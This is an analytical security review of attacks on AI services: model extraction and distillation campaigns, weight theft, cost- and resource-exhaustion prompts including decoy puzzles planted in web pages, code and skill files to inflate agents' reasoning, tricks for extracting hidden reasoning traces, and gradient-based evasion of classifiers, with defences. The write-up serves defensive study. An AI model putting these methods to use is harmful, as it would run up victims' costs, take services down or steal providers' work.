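The attacker also gets very little of the model. The last layer has 131 million parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, or just under 2% of the total, and about 0.4% of the total in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach deeper layers, because the operations between them are not linear, and they found no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. Its width does give some indication of the model's total size, which companies keep secret. Earlier researchers had recovered whole networks by querying them, but only small ones of a much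 simpler type.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. The attack is about ten times cheaper when a customer can use the logit bias and see log-probabilities in the same request. Forbidding that combination makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. With the logit bias alone, an attacker can measure a token's score by trial and error, raising its bonus until the model picks it. The best version of this method needs 3.7 requests per score, compared with a quarter of a request when log-probabilities are also available. Removing the logit bias altogether would stop these attacks, but customers use it for legitimate purposes such as restricting a model to certain words.

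Another research team found the same weakness at about the same time, so a skilled attacker could have found it too. But a provider could limit its use by changing two optional features. A provider can't restrict distillation this way, because an attacker can train a model on any answer that customers would pay for.

### Imitation in 2023

To distil a language model, an attacker collects prompts, records the model's answers and fine-tunes another model (trains it a little further) on the pairs. The attacker may not need an account.

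Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much of ChatGPT's ability this process copies. They gathered conversations that people had posted online or held with public bots, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT, so they did not need to query OpenAI for this data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of it.

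About 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they judged around 70% of the imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the imitators scored no higher than the models they started from, and sometimes lower, and more data did not help.

The raters had responded to style. With more training data, the imitators used lists where ChatGPT did, matched the length of its answers and adopted its authoritative tone, but they often got the facts wrong. Gudibande and colleagues think this happens because a model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text. Fine-tuning on about a thousandth as much data mainly changes how the model presents that knowledge.

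Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. On a test of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, ChatGPT scored 31 and the larger LLaMA 20. Training on general conversations lowered LLaMA's score to 15, but training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers like those in the test raised it from 20 to 27, closing almost two-thirds of the gap. A company with a weak model could therefore copy a particular skill by training on ChatGPT's answers, but not ChatGPT's overall ability. The researchers also expected imitation to work well between companies whose underlying models were equally strong.

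### What the distillers wanted in 2026

The companies that US providers accused in 2026 were building strong models of their own and reportedly targeted particular skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers mainly on reasoning, programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

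Many of the queries sought reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. A trace gives the student model these steps as well as the result, and providers often hide it or show only a summary. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek obtained reasoning anyway by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another approach. The attackers told Gemini that its thinking had to be in the same language as the question, hoping the full reasoning would appear in the reply. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces.

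Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude mark work against a list of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a student model attempts tasks and learns from the teacher model's marks instead of only copying its prose. Gudibande and colleagues had said that this kind of training, which they had not tried, might overturn their conclusion.

The reported volumes are also much larger than those in the 2023 experiments. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a later report in which Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, the total is more than 151 billion tokens, a thousand times the largest set in the 2023 experiments. Those experiments are therefore weak evidence that the recent campaigns failed.

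Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with weapons. But Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT became less toxic and learned to refuse requests as it did. The prompts probably explain the difference. General conversations include refusals, which the imitating model learns along with everything else, whereas a set of programming tasks contains hardly any. Distillation does not remove safeguards by itself, but Anthropic's warning is plausible for the campaigns it describes.

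### The counts and who stands behind them

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from proxy services, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillers' queries with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns in the February report made 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could produce.

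OpenAI has published less about volume. In February it sent a US House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of using new, disguised methods to distil American models (Taipei Times, 2026). In September OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts involved to Moonshot.

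| Source | Accused | Accounts | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | Not named | Not stated | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Part of about 24,000 | Over 13 million |
| Infobae, on Anthropic's later report | Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million, May to July |
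| Infobae, on the same | Moonshot | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Over 23 million, May to July |
| Infobae, on the same | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Infobae, on the same | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 273 in one ten-day operation | Over 3.4 million, June to July |
| IBTimes UK, on OpenAI | Group linked to Moonshot | Over 15,000 users in related activity | Not stated |

The later report also names MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Between the two reports, Anthropic built new tools for spotting coordinated accounts, so the rise in the numbers may reflect better detection as well as more distillation.

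Not every exchange necessarily ends up in a training set. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 queries from its own customers to Claude over ten days and passed the answers off as the work of its Kimi model. Those answers could serve as training data, but they also let Moonshot sell a better product than it had. Zhou and colleagues point out that customers of an intermediary normally cannot check which model answers them. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude as an ordinary programming assistant to build its internal training systems.

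An accusation of distillation makes three claims: that certain accounts sent the queries, that the accused company controlled those accounts, and that it trained a model on the answers. A provider can confirm the first from its own logs. To show who controlled the accounts, Anthropic relied on network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It says this information led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Proof of the training would have to come from the accused company's data or from someone who worked on the training. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic compared the timing of the queries with the company's public product plans, which is suggestive but circumstantial evidence.

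Similar answers are also weak evidence that one model was copied from another. The web contains a lot of text written by commercial models, enough that Gudibande and colleagues built a training set from it. A new model may therefore sound like ChatGPT or Claude because its developers trained it on ordinary web pages.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, IBTimes UK reports. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Mahmood refers to a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve its R1 model, but this falls well short of admitting to distilling a competitor's model.

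In October anonymous sources told the news site The Information that both companies had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train their latest models. Neither the companies nor OpenAI had confirmed this when IBTimes UK wrote about it, and nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data to establish it. Claims of distillation can also go beyond the evidence when no laboratory is involved, as they did after the OpenCode breach.

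The US government sided with the providers. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's list of seven companies includes all of these except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap makes the accusation somewhat more credible, but the agencies may have relied on the providers' own records.

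The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. This is harder to accept from query counts, which cannot show how good the models would have been without those queries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more cautious in an April memo. According to ASIS International, he warned of products that appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, which is roughly what one would expect from the 2023 experiments.

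The companies alleging theft have interests of their own, since they compete with those they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero, and calls its talk of intellectual property theft somewhat loaded. Google itself sells distillation tools and objects only to unauthorised use of Gemini.

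There is good evidence that people linked to several of these laboratories queried the providers' models on a large scale and disguised what they were doing, but the providers hold most of that evidence and outsiders cannot inspect it. How much this querying contributed to the resulting models remains unknown.

Providers can make distillation harder. Anthropic told reporters that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%, and that extracted reasoning tokens had fallen 10 to 100 times. These may be the same measurement, since tenfold and hundredfold falls equal cuts of 90% and 99%. Zhipu reportedly gave up on Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, because of its defences and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The sources behind the October allegations said that others had moved to OpenAI for the same reason. If they are right, part of the reduction at Anthropic came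 from distillers switching to a competitor.

### Copying the weight file

Few leaks of model weights have been documented. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Meta's LLaMA is a clear case. In March 2023, Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted the files online within about a week. A model from the French company Mistral, which appeared on the web in January 2024, is a more doubtful case. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access and said that the model was an old one. Both leaks therefore came through outsiders to whom the developer had given the files. Neither required an intrusion, and no one has shown that the developer's own staff were involved.

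Evidence from the past two years suggests that attackers target a model's interface more than the file containing its weights. Google's analysts saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed groups they track, but they frequently blocked extraction attempts by private companies and researchers. METR's intruders also went through the interface.

Weight theft is probably more common than the record shows. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and SecurityWeek notes that the owner may never find out. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. A company that discovers a theft also has good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

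A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, so copying them out is easier to notice than stealing a password. The weights are normally kept in data centres, but according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers still sometimes keep them on researchers' own machines and laptops. These are harder to defend, and the METR breach began on a researcher's personal server. RAND recommends interfaces that let employees run a model without being able to read the whole weights file.

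### How RAND grades the attackers

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes a range from opportunistic criminals seeking money to highly resourced states. OC3 is especially mixed and includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. Attackers at each level have all the abilities of those below it, and RAND defines a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed to withstand them.

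The researchers also listed 38 ways to get at the weights. Only five are specific to AI, including model extraction and distillation. The other 33 include unpatched software, exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, bribery, planted job candidates and, in the most extreme case, an armed break-in. A model could resist every hostile prompt and still have its weights stolen through a poorly maintained server.

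The experts rated the feasibility of every combination of attack and attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, which leaves most of the list open to attackers well below the level of a leading state. The scores are not probabilities of losing the weights, because RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. If a theft needs four independent steps and each succeeds half the time, the theft succeeds about 6% of the time. For most methods, the scores also assume that the target has the defences of an average technology company.

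RAND's scores, however, describe a single operation, and a determined state can raise its chance of success by trying many times. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but agreed much less about states. They shared a serious concern about insiders and agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific methods was very uncertain.

A thief may also steal know-how, such as an improvement in training, instead of the model file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five grades to this know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it. Some insights can be learned from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so monitoring for large transfers would not catch the theft. The thief would still have to pay to train a model.

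### Which theft is easy, and which is expensive for the owner?

Distillation is the easiest kind of model theft to start and by far the most frequent on record. An attacker needs only the model's answers to begin, and a banned customer can come back through another account. Doing it well is harder, because it also takes a strong base model, advanced chips and people who can use them. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, as assumed earlier, the queries would have cost about $2.4 million at Claude 2's 2024 price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. The comparison is rough, since prices have changed and the query cost leaves out the other resources a distiller needs. But it explains why a laboratory that already has those resources would be tempted, and why few other attackers would bother.

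Extracting parameters cost little while the interface allowed it, but it took expertise and millions of requests, and the result had little value. The best-documented case, a demonstration that OpenAI had approved, matters mainly as a warning that future interface features could leak more.

Weight theft would harm the owner most in a single incident. Once outsiders have the weights, the owner can't revoke access, monitor use or stop them from training away the model's refusals. RAND puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per 1,000 tokens, so the thief can use it for very little money without having paid to train it. The loss also depends on the model's age. The leak of an old Mistral model did far less commercial harm than a leak of the company's newest one would have done.

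Distillation may nevertheless have caused greater total losses so far, because it has happened repeatedly and on a large scale, but nobody has measured those losses. A provider whose model is distilled through paying accounts earns some revenue from the queries, and its later loss of sales depends on how much the distillation improved the competitor's product.

Companies that do not sell models have less reason to worry about distillation than about theft of the weights. Google notes that distillation poses little risk to ordinary users of an AI service, and few competitors would send millions of queries to copy a bank's fraud detector. However, SecurityWeek points out that criminals could study a stolen copy of the detector's weights to learn how the bank recognises fraud, and then design transactions that the detector would miss.

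## How easily can a model service be overloaded or made to run up costs?

An attacker may only want to take a model offline or make it too expensive to run. They can flood the servers with traffic, which works on any website. They can also use a resource-exhaustion attack on the model itself, sending requests that look ordinary but each take far more computing than usual.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that run up the bill of a service that pays for each use. It also covers outages, model extraction and distillation, because all of them depend on an application that lets people run the model without effective limits.

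### Floods of traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers send traffic to one target at once. They usually belong to a botnet, a network of devices that criminals have infected and control remotely. Some attacks fill the target's network connection with data. Others, called HTTP floods, send more web requests than the server can answer. The attacker needs no account with the AI company and no knowledge of its model.

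An attacker can also rent a botnet instead of building one. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) describes a botnet called Aisuru with an estimated one to four million infected devices. Distributors rent out parts of it for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Its largest attack reached 29.7 terabits per second.

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for millions of websites, blocked 8.3 million DDoS attacks in the third quarter of 2025, or about 3,780 an hour. This counts only attacks that its filters recognised and stopped, so it is weak evidence of how often a flood takes a service down. Many were easy to recognise. Nearly 70% of the HTTP floods came from botnets that Cloudflare already knew, and another 20% or so used fake browsers or had other suspicious features.

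The report's only figure for AI companies is that HTTP attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% from August to September 2025, to about four and a half times its earlier level. The report doesn't give the August level, so readers can't tell whether this was a lot of traffic. The 347% is also the largest rise in the sample, and other companies may have seen much less. Yoachimik and Pacheco mention a British opinion poll and a legal review about AI in the same month, but give no evidence that either motivated the attackers.

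Very large floods have since become more common across the internet. Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 network floods above one terabit per second in the first half of the year, with 130 in the first quarter and 805 in the second, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026). Attackers most often targeted the media, production and publishing industry, as Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks hit record scale as 1 Tbps+ campaigns become more common* (2026) reports. AI companies therefore face a growing general danger, but these totals don't show how much of it is aimed at AI.

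### Why a short prompt can take a long time

A language model handles a request in two stages, which *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls prefill and decode. During prefill, the model reads the entire prompt in one pass through the network. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and every token requires another full pass. A 20-token prompt that leads to a 4,000-token answer therefore takes about 4,000 passes. The model also keeps intermediate results for each token in the processor's memory until the answer is finished, so a long answer uses memory as well as computing time.

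A model stops answering when it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches the operator's maximum length. Most resource-exhaustion attacks on language models try to delay that token. Attackers can also target the reasoning trace of a reasoning model, because providers charge for it as output even when they hide it.

Current prices show what this can cost. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, whose latest version covers models released in 2026, put Anthropic's Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens. At that price a normal answer of 500 tokens costs 2.5 cents. Li and colleagues describe a maximum of 32,768 tokens as a common setting, and an answer of that length costs

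32,768 × $50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.64,

or about 66 times as much. The 20-token prompt adds no more than a tenth of a cent, even at the price for output. At the $270 per million that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same answer would cost $8.85.

An account that sent ten such prompts a minute to Fable 5 all day would use about $23,600 of computing at list price, close to the $28,600 a day that the thieves of METR's key spent. Many services allow ten requests a minute, but a provider that also limits tokens per minute would stop the account much earlier. The provider's own cost is lower than the list price, which presumably includes its profit.

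### Who pays for the extra tokens

Whether the attack makes financial sense depends on who gets the bill. The table is based on a single 32,768-token answer costing $1.64. The $20 subscription is hypothetical.

| How the attacker reaches the model | What the attacker pays | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Own metered account | $1.64 | Nobody, but other customers may have to wait |
| Free chatbot | Nothing | The company that runs the chatbot |
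| Flat-rate subscription | $20 a month, however many answers | The company that sells it, after about 12 such answers |
| Content planted where the victim's model reads it | The cost of publishing it once | Whoever pays for the victim's tokens, at every reading |

An attacker who uses their own metered account pays the provider for the attack traffic. That could still be worthwhile for someone who wants an outage, but it is a poor way to hurt the provider's finances. If the attacker uses a stolen key, the key's owner gets the bill.

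Free access removes the attacker's cost. Li and colleagues note that outside companies offered free promotional use of four of the eight models they tested. Subscriptions and free chatbots have the same weakness for the operator, whose costs rise with every token while its income stays the same. A small company that builds a free assistant on someone else's model is worse off than the model's owner, because it pays the full list price.

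Planting content costs the attacker the least relative to the damage, because other people send the requests. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-5 normally used about 560 reasoning tokens to answer a factual question, but 3,610 when the page it consulted contained a planted puzzle. At $10 per million tokens, the extra 3,050 tokens cost about three cents. If models read the page 100,000 times, the victims would pay a total of about $3,050. The attacker can't control when models read the page, and the attack has no effect if none do.

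### How researchers made models run longer

The first attacks of this kind, in 2020, used inputs called sponge examples because they soak up energy and time. The attacks' inventors found these inputs with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly alters the inputs that took longest to process and drops the others. Inputs of just 50 characters raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from one millisecond to as much as six seconds. The method suited the translation models of the time, but Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, found that it had little effect on modern LLMs, which are built differently and handle unusual words better.

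Dong and colleagues therefore targeted the end-of-sequence token directly. Their program, Engorgio, calculates how each change to a prompt would affect the probability of that token at every position, then adjusts the prompt to make the token less likely. On 13 open models, the resulting prompts produced answers that were roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal and often reached at least 90% of the maximum length. Because the calculation requires the model's weights, the attack suits targets that run a published model on their own server, but it doesn't work directly on commercial models whose weights are secret.

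AutoDoS, an attack that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Crabs*, needs access only to the model's answers. It expands a simple question into a tree of more detailed questions and refines the tree until the model writes a very long reply. *Crabs* reports that response time rose more than 250-fold and that one prompt could work on several models. It presents the attack mainly as a threat to free services, which is consistent with the table above.

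Kumar and colleagues put decoy puzzles, like those Zhou and colleagues describe, in the material the model reads rather than in the user's prompt. The attacker adds instructions that give the model a reason to solve the puzzle before it answers the user's question. The user sees nothing odd except perhaps a delay.

In one test, three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the hardest problems were not the best decoys. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models spend longest on tasks with many small steps that they can check, because each check can lead them to go back and try again. For most experiments, the researchers used a planning puzzle of this type. They had a second language model write variations on it and kept the ones that led to the longest reasoning.

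They tried a general decoy, which fits any page, on nine models and three sets of questions. The number of reasoning tokens, which they use as a measure of cost and delay, rose up to 13-fold on FreshQA (factual questions about the world), 46-fold on SQuAD (questions about a given passage) and 12-fold on MuSR (stories that require several steps of deduction). The averages for OpenAI's o1 model were as follows:

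| Questions | Normal reasoning tokens | With the decoy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times |

With the decoy, o1 used a little over 7,000 tokens whatever the question was (third column), so the 46-fold increase on SQuAD mainly reflects how little reasoning those questions normally need. The number of extra tokens is more useful than the multiple for estimating costs.

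A decoy tailored to the subject of the page did more damage, raising GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA to 15,500 tokens, almost 28 times the normal amount, though its answers lost a tenth of the credit for sticking to the question. Answers were usually about as accurate as before, but Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, which a user might notice.

Programming agents were vulnerable too, to varying degrees. Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in code, in project descriptions and in skill files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of task. The worst of the decoys increased reasoning 12.7-fold in OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model, but only 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code. All the resulting programs still passed their tests.

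Kumar and colleagues also conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. On FreshQA, the general decoy increased reasoning fourfold in o3-mini and sixfold in the later GPT-5. On SQuAD, the increase was 35-fold in o3-mini and 20-fold in GPT-5. The higher price per token is a more certain reason why the attack now costs victims more.

### ThinkTrap and the ordinary prompts

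ThinkTrap searches for short prompts that make a commercial model give long answers, without knowing how the model works inside. Trying random combinations of words would take too many queries, so the program searches over lists of 20 numbers instead. A fixed random matrix expands each list into a representation of a 20-token prompt, and the program picks the nearest real tokens from a public model's vocabulary. It sends the resulting text to the target and counts the tokens in the answer. After each batch, it keeps the lists that produced the longest answers and draws new ones near them.

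Li and colleagues tested this on eight models through their public interfaces, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and an OpenAI reasoning model. They counted an answer of about 4,096 tokens as a success. Four models reached that length after a search of 10,000 tokens, and the others needed up to 100,000. The search cost about two cents for DeepSeek R1, ten cents for Gemini and 44 cents for the OpenAI model. The quickest searches took a few minutes, and the rest took less than an hour.

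A prompt found for one model seldom works on another. Prompts that Li and colleagues prepared for a small DeepSeek model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models. They transferred well only to models whose late training used the same DeepSeek data, which suggests that the weakness comes from that stage. But at these prices, an attacker can afford to repeat the search for each target.

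Attackers may not even need this search. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected ordinary-looking instructions that ask for impractical and meaningless tasks, and found that they produced excessively long answers from a wide range of commercial and open models. People wrote the first examples, and a group of AI agents then generated more. Adding a jailbreak made the effect stronger. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) also reports that plain text in normal use can trigger excessive output.

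This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that prompts of this general kind were unreliable and often failed on DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2, but the two studies used different prompts. Li and colleagues used 20 difficult questions that GPT-4o wrote, sometimes with a request for a longer explanation. A model can stop once it has answered a difficult question, whereas Chen and colleagues chose tasks with no sensible stopping point. If their result holds up, anyone who can type a request can carry out the attack, and the difficult part is getting past the operator's limits.

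### From a small server to a public service

In *ThinkTrap*, Li and colleagues reduced private servers to 1% of their capacity, although the abstract can give the impression that they did this to commercial services. They sent the commercial models only a limited number of trial queries, at volumes a normal customer might produce, and ran the damaging tests on their university's machines with permission.

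One of those machines had four RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer graphics cards from 2018, and ran a small 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers sent it ten prepared prompts a minute. Each one kept the server busy for about four minutes, so around 40 were soon running at once. After the 80th prompt the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed. A second server, with eight data-centre processors and a 70-billion-parameter model, also slowed badly at the same rate of requests.

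In a further test, the small server coped with the attack when Li and colleagues limited each answer to 128 tokens, but not when they allowed 256. If every answer ran to the limit, the attack required 21 tokens a second in the first case and 43 in the second, so the server's capacity was between the two. By comparison, Li and colleagues list 88.8 billion tokens of use for Gemini 2.5 Pro in one week of June 2025, or about 147,000 a second, and that figure probably covers only one intermediary's traffic.

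Scaling up the attack in proportion would take between 3,400 and 7,000 accounts, each sending ten prompts a minute. The comparison is crude, because the Gemini figure includes input tokens, which take less work to process, and because a large provider has spare capacity. But it shows why one account would not bring down a major service. An organised group might manage it, since the distillers that Anthropic described had more than 20,000 accounts in a single network. A single attacker is a much greater threat to a company with only a few processors of its own.

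All of this evidence comes from experiments, which show that a crafted prompt can exhaust a small server. Tracing a public outage to such a prompt would require the service's own records of who sent each request and how many tokens it produced. Cloudflare's figures can't show whether this has happened, because its filters look for unusual traffic, and a short prompt from a valid account is one normal request. The operator would see slow replies and busy processors, which a sudden rise in popularity also causes, so victims may have blamed heavy demand for any outages that crafted prompts caused.

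The denial-of-service case among OWASP's references is an incident at Sourcegraph, which makes code search software. The reference's title mentions manipulated API limits. An intruder who can raise those limits can overload the service with ordinary requests, without a specially crafted prompt.

### Limits, budgets and scheduling

The simplest protection is to limit the length of each answer. In the earlier example of ten Fable 5 requests a minute, a limit of 1,024 tokens would cut the daily cost from about $23,600 to about $740. The limit has to count hidden reasoning, or an attacker can run up the bill before the visible answer begins. But a planted decoy may then use up all the allowed tokens, and Kumar and colleagues warn that the user may pay for an incomplete or empty answer.

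Limiting the length of answers controls costs better than it prevents overload. On the small server, a maximum of 1,024 tokens was hardly better than none, because the cards still couldn't finish ten answers of that length in a minute. Only the 128-token limit kept the service stable, but it allows roughly a hundred words, which is too short for most purposes. Larger servers can handle higher limits, but the right level has to be worked out for each server based on its capacity.

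Operators can also limit how much each customer uses. A limit on the number of requests does little here, because the attack makes each request do more work. A budget in tokens or dollars matches the cost much better. OWASP recommends user quotas together with timeouts, a maximum input size and a limit on the number of queued actions. An attacker can get around an individual budget by opening more accounts, so a free service also needs to make new accounts expensive or slow to obtain.

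When planted content makes a model use extra tokens, they count towards the individual budget of the innocent user whose model read the page, and that user gets cut off. A better control in this case is to set the amount of reasoning before the model reads anything untrusted. Some of OpenAI's models let developers choose a level of effort, and Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the choice on the user's question alone. A planted puzzle then could not affect the level chosen. The drawback is that a question which looks easy but depends on a difficult document will get too little reasoning.

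Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial and open filters against prompt injection, and none flagged the decoys, which contain nothing harmful. Having another model rewrite the page before use worked much better than their overall verdict of "largely ineffective" suggests. It removed the roughly sixfold increase in reasoning caused by the general decoy, and left only a 1.5-fold increase for the tailored one. But the answers were less accurate than normal, and the rewriting uses tokens on every page, including harmless ones.

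Li and colleagues also tried to detect runaway answers by looking for repeated sequences of four tokens. The server still collapsed after several tens of attack prompts, because the long answers varied too much for the check to detect them. Checking every answer also slowed the service even before the attack took effect.

Scheduling worked best in their tests. The server gives each request up to 1,024 tokens of work and then sends it to the back of the queue, rather than finishing one answer before starting the next. This stops a runaway answer from blocking the others, and the service stayed up when a single user attacked it. Legitimate requests for long answers took longer because they also had to rejoin the queue repeatedly.

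Several attackers at once can still fill that queue. If 39 runaway requests are waiting alongside one legitimate request, the legitimate one gets a fortieth of the turns. Dividing the turns equally among customers instead of requests would limit an attacker who sent all 39 from one account to half the capacity, but an attacker with 39 accounts would still get 39 of every 40 turns. Scheduling also doesn't lower the bill, because the runaway answers continue, more slowly, until they reach some other limit.

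*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches. The system estimates how much computing each prompt will need, uses the estimate to decide the order of work, then pushes excessively long answers towards an ending. In tests on six models, a server under attack could handle up to six times as many users with the system as without it (a 500% increase), though the undefended server may have been serving very few.

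## How easily can a crafted input fool a classifier or filter?

In an evasion attack, someone alters the spam email, malicious program or photograph of a face that a model has to classify, so that the model runs normally but gives the wrong answer. Overloading a model, by contrast, leaves its answers correct but makes them late or too expensive. Unlike prompt injection or a jailbreak, evasion also works on models that don't follow instructions. Researchers who have a copy of the classifier can nearly always evade it. Criminals evade classifiers too, but they seem to use mostly tricks that are older than the research.

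### Moving an input across the boundary

A classifier describes each input by a list of numbers, called features, and calculates a score from them. The inputs whose score lies exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the standard formulation. For an input *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker *A* looks for an altered input *A*(*x*) such that

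*f*(*A*(*x*)) ≠ *y*, while ‖*A*(*x*) − *x*‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here *f* is the classifier and ε is the largest change allowed. The subscript *p* determines how to measure the change. With *p* = 2, for example, the measure is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Take an invented spam filter with two features, each between 0 and 1. The first, *x*₁, measures suspicious wording, and the second, *x*₂, measures ordinary business wording. The filter blocks an email if the score

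*s* = 4*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 1

is above zero. An email at (0.6, 0.3) scores 2.4 − 0.9 − 1 = 0.5, so the filter blocks it. The gradient, which lists how fast the score rises with each feature, is (4, −3). Its length is 5, so the nearest point on the boundary is 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 away. If the spammer moves the email by 0.11 directly against the gradient, it lands at (0.512, 0.366), scores −0.05 and gets through.

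A spammer who knows nothing about gradients could add business wording. *x*₂ would then have to rise by about 0.17, a larger change than 0.11, but the recipient has no original email to compare the spam with.

Gradients are much more useful for images, which have thousands of features, especially when the change must be invisible. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker uses the gradient to choose whether to raise or lower each pixel by 0.01, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.01.

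A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, so the attacker takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. An attacker can set a pixel to almost any value, but a change to a program's features is useful only if someone can build a working program with those features. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) examines this difficulty for Windows malware.

### What the attacker has to know

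The number of queries depends on what the attacker knows about the model. The figures below are OWASP's typical values.

| Setting | What the attacker has | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Full knowledge of the model | About a tenth as many as in the query-only setting |
| Transfer | A similar model to practise on | None |
| Query-only | The target's answers | Thousands |

In the white-box setting, the attacker calculates the target model's gradient directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker calculates the gradient of a substitute model and relies on the target making similar mistakes. Raff and colleagues note that many image classifiers start from networks trained on the same public dataset, ImageNet, so some of the classifiers' details are easy to guess.

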